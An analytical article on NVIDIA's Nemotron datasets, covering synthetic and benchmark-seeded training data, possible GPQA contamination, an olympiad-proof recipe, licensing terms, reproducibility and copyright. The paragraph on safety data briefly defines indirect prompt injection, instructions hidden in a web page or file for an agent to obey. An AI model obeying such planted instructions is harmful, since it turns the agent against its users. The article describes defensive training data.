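NVIDIA noticed only after it had started training Nemotron 3 Nano that the classifiers had given high scores to some uninformative translations, such as everyday conversations and advertisements. This is possibly because machine translation turns trivial pages into tidy English that resembles the good pages the classifiers were trained on. Before publishing the dataset, NVIDIA used a language model to filter it again, which removed about 10.6% of the tokens and slightly improved benchmark scores in an internal test. The public dataset is therefore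 slightly better than the one used to train Nemotron 3 Nano, but searching it won't find everything the model was trained on.

NVIDIA had Qwen3 32B rewrite all the Python files in its GitHub collection and translate them into C++, and found that the translations improved the model's ability to write C++. It tested each rewritten Python file for syntax errors and measured whether its quality had improved, but neither check shows that the new program still does what the old one did.

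Another December dataset contains difficult science questions. NVIDIA selected 14 million advanced documents and ordered them to cover as many topics as possible. A larger Qwen model wrote graduate-level questions, each inspired by a document, then answered them without seeing the documents. The set has 4.3 million questions with reasoning and answers, totaling 31.7 billion tokens. This method requires much more reasoning from the model than summarizing a page would, but the answers depend on Qwen's own knowledge.

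### Questions modeled on benchmarks

With Nemotron 3 Ultra, in June 2026, NVIDIA moved further from general web text toward data for particular skills. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) includes separate tests of three additions. In each test, NVIDIA took a partly trained model and continued its training for 100 billion tokens, with and without the new data:

| Data added | Benchmark | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
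| Legal | LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 64.6 | 74.7 |
| Fact-seeking questions | SimpleQA (short factual questions), as multiple choice | 40.2 | 50.2 |
| Benchmark-seeded questions | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| Benchmark-seeded questions | MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| Benchmark-seeded questions | Code average | 73.2 | 75.1 |
| Benchmark-seeded questions | Commonsense average | 72.9 | 74.5 |
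| Benchmark-seeded questions | Math average | 87.6 | 87.9 |

The legal data includes American federal regulations and 5.4 million summaries of court decisions, which would help any model answer legal questions. Other parts closely match tasks in LegalBench. One set contains questions about whether the plaintiffs and defendants in a case all come from different states, which can decide whether a federal court may hear it. Another is about whether a paragraph of a judgment states facts, a rule or a conclusion. NVIDIA put "LegalBench" in the name of a set about contract clauses. Some of the 10-point gain must come from practice at these kinds of question rather than a better grasp of law, but the test can't measure how much.

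To make the benchmark-seeded questions, NVIDIA gave language models examples from the training portions of public benchmarks and had them write new questions of the same type. The earlier August 2025 release already had 82 billion tokens in a category called "MMLU SFT", which contains questions in the style of MMLU.

The obvious objection is that this teaches to the test. People use GPQA and MMLU-Pro scores to judge a model's general knowledge of science, but a model that has practiced on thousands of imitations may score higher without a matching improvement on work that looks different. Niklaus and colleagues had given the same warning about question-and-answer rewrites, which resemble benchmarks only in format. Here the seeds also make the data resemble benchmarks in subject and difficulty.

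NVIDIA responds that it did not use held-out test portions to generate the data. It says it used the seeds to show the generating model what a task looks like, and that the new questions exercise the underlying ability without reproducing test questions. NVIDIA mixes many formats and subjects to try to teach skills that transfer between tasks.

Using only training portions is a reasonable safeguard for benchmarks that have them, but GPQA was published purely as a test. On Hugging Face, all its questions sit in a single file section labeled "train". In the model card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a fact sheet about the model and its data, NVIDIA (2026) lists the "train splits" of GPQA, MMLU-Pro and dozens of other benchmarks as seeds. If the GPQA seeds came from the Hugging Face "train" section, they were the test questions, and the generated questions could closely resemble the ones used for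 scoring.

It's unclear from these scores whether the training transferred broadly. The GPQA score rose by 11 points and the other four by less than 2 each, which is more uneven than one would expect from broad transfer. But the model started only about 6 points above random guessing on GPQA's four-choice questions. It may have learned more science than its answers in that format showed, so a little practice with the format could have raised its score a lot. A convincing test of transfer would use benchmarks that don't resemble any of the seeds.

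In the same card, NVIDIA also lists SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, among the seeds for a set of post-training tasks about choosing code patches. It reports that the model scored 51.56 on that test, but the score is hard to interpret without knowing which problems went into training.

### Supervised examples, preference pairs and tasks

NVIDIA's open post-training data began with the Llama-Nemotron Post-Training Dataset of 2025, made for its adapted versions of Meta's Llama models. A second version followed for NVIDIA's own Nemotron models. The third, Nemotron-Post-Training-v3, is a collection of separate datasets. NVIDIA listed eight of them in March 2026, when the collection was for Nemotron 3 Nano, and added more with Ultra in June. Much of the newer data concerns agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps. One set made for Nemotron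 3.5 Lightning has 614,773 examples of coding agents at work. The original dataset still supplies science questions for newer models to answer.

Post-training data comes in three main forms. One is the supervised example, which contains a prompt and a complete response, often including the reasoning or tool calls that led to it. For instance, it might contain the question "How many days are there from March 3 to April 17?", the working and the answer, 45. The model learns to predict the response token by token, much as in pretraining.

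A preference pair contains one prompt, two responses and a judgment about which is better. Both responses might give the answer 45, but one might explain the calculation more clearly. Developers use such pairs to train a reward model, which can then score responses that no person has judged. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets serve this purpose. A reward model can also help make supervised examples. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the Chinese model GLM-5 generated sets of four candidate responses for chat conversations, and NVIDIA's reward model picked the best. This produced about 1.3 million examples.

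A reinforcement-learning task contains a prompt and a way to score the result, but no response to copy. For the date question, it would contain the number 45 and a program to compare it with the model's answer. The model tries several times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For a coding task, the scoring program might run the finished software. Briski (2026) announced Nemotron-RL-Agentic-Terminal-Pivot, a dataset of this type for coding agents, in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and NeMo Switchyard Deliver Faster, Smarter, More Efficient*.

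Other language models wrote most of the supervised responses, so NVIDIA filters them for flaws. It deletes repetitive reasoning and incomplete examples, such as those that call a tool the prompt never defined. Its audits also found that some of these models produced reasoning that favored particular political entities or promoted nationalist narratives. NVIDIA removes such examples by searching for keywords and patterns, which will miss bias that comes from omitting information.

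NVIDIA's safety data covers several problems. For refusal training, NVIDIA pairs safe responses with harmful requests from collections that include RedTeam-2K and its own content-safety dataset. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, it lists one safety set of 44,091 examples and another of 132,067 translated examples, compared with 2.1 million in a single science set. The gap shows that NVIDIA put more effort into science, but it is a poor measure of how well the model refuses, since refusing may take fewer examples to learn.

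Other datasets deal with risks that matter more for agents. NVIDIA generated examples about malicious code and examples of indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping that an agent will obey them. It also made abstention data, in which the right response to a question is to admit not knowing the answer. Separate datasets train moderation models, which check other models' inputs and outputs for unsafe content or personal information.

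### A full recipe for olympiad math

In September 2026 NVIDIA published *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which adapts Nemotron 3 Ultra to write proofs for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students. The release includes two specialized models with their training data and code, the proofs submitted to the contest, and a benchmark of 200 new problems.

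The team started with 15,879 hard proof problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote several proofs for each problem and had up to three more rounds to repair those that fell short. The pipeline also generated grades for the proofs (0, 0.5 or 1), then assessments of whether the grades were reliable. After removing incomplete and badly formed outputs, the team had four types of supervised example:

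| What the model learns to do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Write a proof | 58,543 |
| Repair a proof | 67,971 |
| Grade a proof | 236,360 |
| Check a grade | 52,016 |

About 70% of the examples teach the model to judge proofs so it can choose among its own attempts. The team kept only some of the proofs graded zero, to prevent bad proofs from dominating the mix.

For reinforcement learning, NVIDIA gave Nemotron 3 Ultra four attempts at each problem in a larger set and kept the 9,597 problems that it solved one, two or three times. If a model always fails or always succeeds at a problem, every attempt gets the same score, so there is no better attempt to reinforce. A proof has no single final answer for a program to check, so another language model has to grade it.

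The supervised training used 512 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, and the reinforcement learning used 1,088. Most outsiders can study this recipe or reuse its data but could not repeat the whole process.

The finished system scored 30 out of 42 at IMO 2026, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Official graders gave it full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The result reflects extensive search as well as the training data. The system made 384 attempts at each problem in the first round, could continue for up to seven more rounds, and used about 4,800 chip-hours in total.

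The contest also showed that model graders can be too lenient. The system's own graders estimated its score at about 32 because they gave too much credit to its proofs for the two problems it failed, and a separate panel of models made the same error. Moshkov and colleagues concluded that model graders probably miss the same flaws. Models also graded the training proofs, so some of the published examples may train models to make the same mistakes.

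## How open the data is

NVIDIA publishes the Nemotron datasets under several sets of terms. The original Nemotron-CC comes under Common Crawl's terms of use, while some later datasets have Creative Commons licenses. On Hugging Face, where NVIDIA hosts its data, *Nemotron-Pretraining-Specialized-v1.2* has the tags CC BY 4.0 and CC BY 2.0. Anyone may copy, change and sell text under these licenses if they credit the source. *How NVIDIA Builds Open Data for AI* lists Nemotron-ClimbMix, a ready-made pretraining mix, under CC BY-NC 4.0, which prohibits commercial use.

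Nemotron-CC-v2 has much stricter terms. Users must accept the NVIDIA Data Agreement for Model Training, dated August 15, 2025. The same agreement probably covers Nemotron-CC-v2.1. NVIDIA lists the two datasets together in the card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, and says that apart from a small sample, its data requires approval and comes with a license for model training.

The difference makes some sense. Much of Nemotron-CC-v2 is web text that other people wrote, and NVIDIA can't license their copyright, whereas Specialized-v1.2 consists of questions and answers that language models generated for NVIDIA.

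### The data agreement

In the agreement, NVIDIA (2025) sets these main conditions:

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Internal training of the user's own AI models |
| Sharing | No selling, sublicensing, distributing or displaying the data |
| Test results | No publishing of results about the datasets without NVIDIA's written consent; results about models trained on them are exempt |
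| Ending the contract | Either side can end it on 30 days' notice; it ends at once if the user breaks it or joins a lawsuit against NVIDIA over the data |
| After it ends | The user deletes the data but keeps any models |
| Claims by third parties | The user indemnifies NVIDIA against claims arising from the user's own use of the data |

The "internal" restriction applies only to the data. Developers own the models they train on it, and NVIDIA confirms on the dataset's page that they may release those models under a proprietary or open-source license. However, Qwen and DeepSeek models generated part of the August 2025 release, so NVIDIA warns that those models' licenses may also apply to any model trained on it.

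The agreement is more restrictive for people who want to study the data. Read literally, it forbids searching the data for personal information or benchmark questions, because that isn't training a model. Publishing the results would probably also require NVIDIA's consent. Although NVIDIA sounds more permissive on the dataset's page, a cautious university lawyer would still go by the agreement. On that page, NVIDIA says people may use the data freely to "train and evaluate" and gives an email address for reporting privacy or copyright problems.

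The termination clause also makes training harder to reproduce. NVIDIA can end the agreement for any reason, and the user then has 14 days to delete the data, except for archive copies required by law. A developer would then keep its model but could no longer repeat the training. A news publisher that also trains models would lose the data immediately if it sued NVIDIA over the data.

NVIDIA can also refuse requests for access. Crepaldi, in *Request for access to Nemotron datasets*, wrote that NVIDIA had declined applications for Nemotron-CC-v2 and one other dataset, and asked why. One complaint is not enough to tell how often this happens. Hugging Face counted 26,728 downloads of Nemotron-CC-v2 in one month, though one user can account for many of those.

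### Permissive licenses and open source

On its Hugging Face home page, NVIDIA describes the Nemotron datasets as "released under permissive licenses". In software, a permissive license lets people copy, change and redistribute a program with few conditions. That describes the CC BY datasets well but not Nemotron-CC-v2, which people who download it may not redistribute. The model cards have a more accurate phrase, "permissively licensed for model training purposes", because the Nemotron-CC-v2 agreement gives developers a lot of freedom with their models but very little with the data. NVIDIA went further in a post introducing its math dataset, *Nemotron-CC-Math*, and wrote that "high-quality pretraining data should be open".

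The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It applies to whole AI systems and requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but the developer doesn't have to publish all the data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this definition with stricter proposals for a European one, under which every training token would have to be redistributable. A model trained on Nemotron-CC-v2 could meet the Open Source Initiative's definition but not the stricter proposals.

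### Could an outsider rebuild a Nemotron model?

In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the paper that introduced the model family, NVIDIA promised to release "all data for which we hold redistribution rights", but in the conclusion it promised "most of the training data".

In its card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA (2026) counts 226 training datasets with a total of 14.8 trillion tokens. The released pretraining collections on the card add up to about 12.0 trillion, or 81%, although NVIDIA may not have counted the two totals in the same way. The main categories are:

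| Material | Tokens | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
| English web text, rewrites and translations | 9.1T | The text |
| GitHub code and generated code data | 1.7T | References to the GitHub files, and the generated text |
| Web pages with math or code | 0.56T | The text |
| Specialized, instruction-style and legal data | 0.66T | The text |
| Web pages in 15 other languages | 0.81T | A description of the sources and filtering |
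| Five private datasets from third parties | Not given | The names |
| Nine private NVIDIA datasets | Not given | The names, and in one case the model used |

Some gaps matter more than others. Someone could approximate the multilingual data, because NVIDIA names the three Common Crawl snapshots it used and outlines the filtering. The GitHub references are useful only while the files remain online. The third-party datasets include a translation archive from TAUS and programming problems from HackerRank, which NVIDIA presumably has no right to share. It is less clear why the promise would exclude NVIDIA's own Minesweeper and Sudoku data, unless the undisclosed models used to make it came with restrictive terms. The card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, published two months later, adds a sixth private third-party dataset, from Mercor.

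Post-training data is less well documented. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA (2026) listed the models and source datasets used to generate chat, safety and tool-calling examples, but gave the size of each set as "Undisclosed". NVIDIA later gave example counts for the Lightning safety sets.

Even the public sources are hard to match exactly. For more than thirty of them, NVIDIA gives "Legacy Download" instead of a collection date, so an outsider can't tell which version it used. The released Nemotron-CC-v2.1 also differs slightly from the version used to train Nemotron 3 Nano. Ultra trained for about 20 trillion tokens, more than the card's total, so its training must have repeated some text. To reproduce the run, an outsider would need to know how often each source appeared.

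An exact copy is therefore out of reach, but a model of similar quality is not, as a German project showed in 2026.

### What others have trained

Soofi S, a German-English model from a publicly funded German consortium, came out in July 2026. Droste and colleagues used the same architecture as Nemotron 3 Nano and built most of their training mix from NVIDIA's data. The three Nemotron-CC releases supplied 11.6 trillion of the 23.05 trillion tokens in the pool for the main training phase, counting repeats. Adding NVIDIA's code, math, specialized and instruction-style datasets brings the total to roughly 19 trillion, or 82%.

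Droste and colleagues compared the pretrained model with others, using the same prompts and settings for all of them:

| Model | How Droste and colleagues class it | English average | German average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | Open source | 77.3 | 85.3 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Open source | 75.8 | 74.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Open weight | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open weight | 79.0 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | Open weight | 81.3 | 87.6 |

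Soofi S matched Nemotron 3 Nano in English and beat it in German, which had a larger share of the Soofi mix. This is good evidence that outsiders can reproduce the quality of NVIDIA's smaller pretrained model with the data NVIDIA has released. Training Soofi S took about 253,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's B200 chips. It scored lower than Nemotron on LBPP, a coding test designed to limit contamination, with 31.0 against 38.1. The experiment also covers only pretraining, and most of NVIDIA's private datasets appear from their names to be for later stages of training.

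In the table, Droste and colleagues class Nemotron 3 Nano as open-weight, alongside Gemma and Qwen, even though they relied on NVIDIA's data more than anyone else's. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, but most disclose little more about the training data than a token count. NVIDIA discloses far more than that, but less than Ai2, the American non-profit behind Olmo, which publishes its training text under a license that permits redistribution, along with code and intermediate versions of the model. The December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard of what AI developers disclose, scored 13 companies but not NVIDIA.

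Droste and colleagues judge their own model, Soofi S, more generously. They say it meets the Open Source Initiative's definition and misses the stricter European standard in only one component, a licensed archive of German newspapers that makes up 1.3% of the main pool. That overlooks NVIDIA's terms, under which the Soofi team cannot redistribute Nemotron-CC-v2. This dataset alone supplies 5.6 trillion tokens, or 24% of the pool. Anyone who wants to rebuild the mix has to apply to NVIDIA for it and could be turned down.

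Other developers have used the data in quite different proportions. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with 314 billion parameters that Motif Technologies trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens. The company used every released part of NVIDIA's pretraining collection and filtered some parts further. The remaining Nemotron text made up about 70% of the corpus. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller Italian-English model trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. The only NVIDIA data it used was the instruction-style pretraining data, which made up 13% of the second training stage, 41% of the third, and about 14% of the total.

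Small projects also use NVIDIA's data. One is nanochat, the researcher Andrej Karpathy's project for training small models cheaply. According to *How NVIDIA Builds Open Data for AI*, nanochat's speed-training version adopted NVIDIA's ClimbMix as its default data. Switching from FineWeb-Edu cut the computing time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by roughly a third.

### Searching for test questions

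The Soofi project also shows what outsiders can catch when data is public. Its training mix included QA-base, a small dataset of paraphrased benchmark questions that NVIDIA had no part in making. Shortly after its release, people inspecting QA-base found paraphrased GPQA test questions. The Soofi team's software had selected benchmark sections by label, so it included the GPQA test questions, which were labeled "train".

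Droste and colleagues confirmed the error and found it had also affected three other sources: TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. They withdrew their GPQA results and published a corrected dataset. They had not noticed the problem during routine monitoring. GPQA scores rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 late in pretraining, while scores on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, rose by 18.3 points.

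The Soofi team's mistake makes the question about NVIDIA's own benchmark-seeded data more pressing. The Ultra card lists the "train splits" of GPQA, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and several Inverse Scaling tasks among the seeds for NVIDIA's generated pretraining questions. These include all four sources behind the Soofi team's mistake. NVIDIA says it did not use held-out test portions, and it may have checked by hand what each split contained. But the Soofi case shows that a team can easily make this mistake in good faith, and that a normal-looking rise in scores does not rule it out.

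A search of the generated questions could settle the matter. An outside researcher could freely publish the results for a CC BY dataset, but would probably have to ask NVIDIA first for one under the data agreement.

### Copyright and disclosure

On the Nemotron-CC-v2 page, NVIDIA gives two legal arguments for its approach. The first is that copyright protects how a fact is expressed but not the fact itself, so anyone may learn facts from a page. The second is that fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission, covers transformative uses such as model training. NVIDIA says it designed the agreement to limit people to uses that fair use protects, which explains the ban on sharing and the odd phrase about training models "with facts and ideas".

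These arguments are stronger for training a model than for publishing a dataset. NVIDIA also distributes copies of the pages, and a court could judge that separately. Allowing recipients to use the copies only for training helps NVIDIA argue that distribution serves the same purpose. Rewritten pages probably carry less legal risk because their wording is new, but a close paraphrase can still infringe copyright.

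NVIDIA's agreement leaves the legal risk with the user. It grants no rights in copyrighted material inside the datasets, makes the user solely responsible for using that material lawfully, and gives no warranty against infringement. Free datasets often come without a warranty, but this agreement also includes an indemnity. A small developer might have to cover NVIDIA's losses if a rights holder sued both of them over the developer's model. As a precaution, Ciarfaglia and colleagues gave each training record a copyright risk score and deleted those above a threshold.

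In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, filed in a California federal court in March 2024, novelists alleged that NVIDIA had copied their books without permission to train its earlier NeMo Megatron models. The books were in Books3, a collection taken from a pirate library. NVIDIA does not list Books3 among the public datasets for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and Nemotron-CC comes from web pages. A broad ruling on whether training is fair use would affect both datasets, but one based on the use of pirated copies would have less bearing on pages that their publishers had put online.

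The New York Times and a Danish rights group have asked Common Crawl, the source of Nemotron-CC, to remove publishers' articles from its archive. They object that the archive supplies AI developers with journalism nobody has paid for. Removing an article from the archive would not remove it from NVIDIA's datasets or from copies other developers have already downloaded.

Two laws require developers to disclose some of what they train on. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training content that lists the main datasets and the most heavily crawled web domains. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to describe their data sources and state whether the data includes copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic text.

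NVIDIA's model cards list data sources, collection periods, many dataset sizes and the models that generated synthetic text. For web pages, however, the Ultra card names the Common Crawl snapshots rather than the websites, so a publisher can't tell from the card how many of its articles NVIDIA used. The publisher could search the data for its articles, but before downloading Nemotron-CC-v2 it would have to confirm that it intends to use the dataset only for training models.
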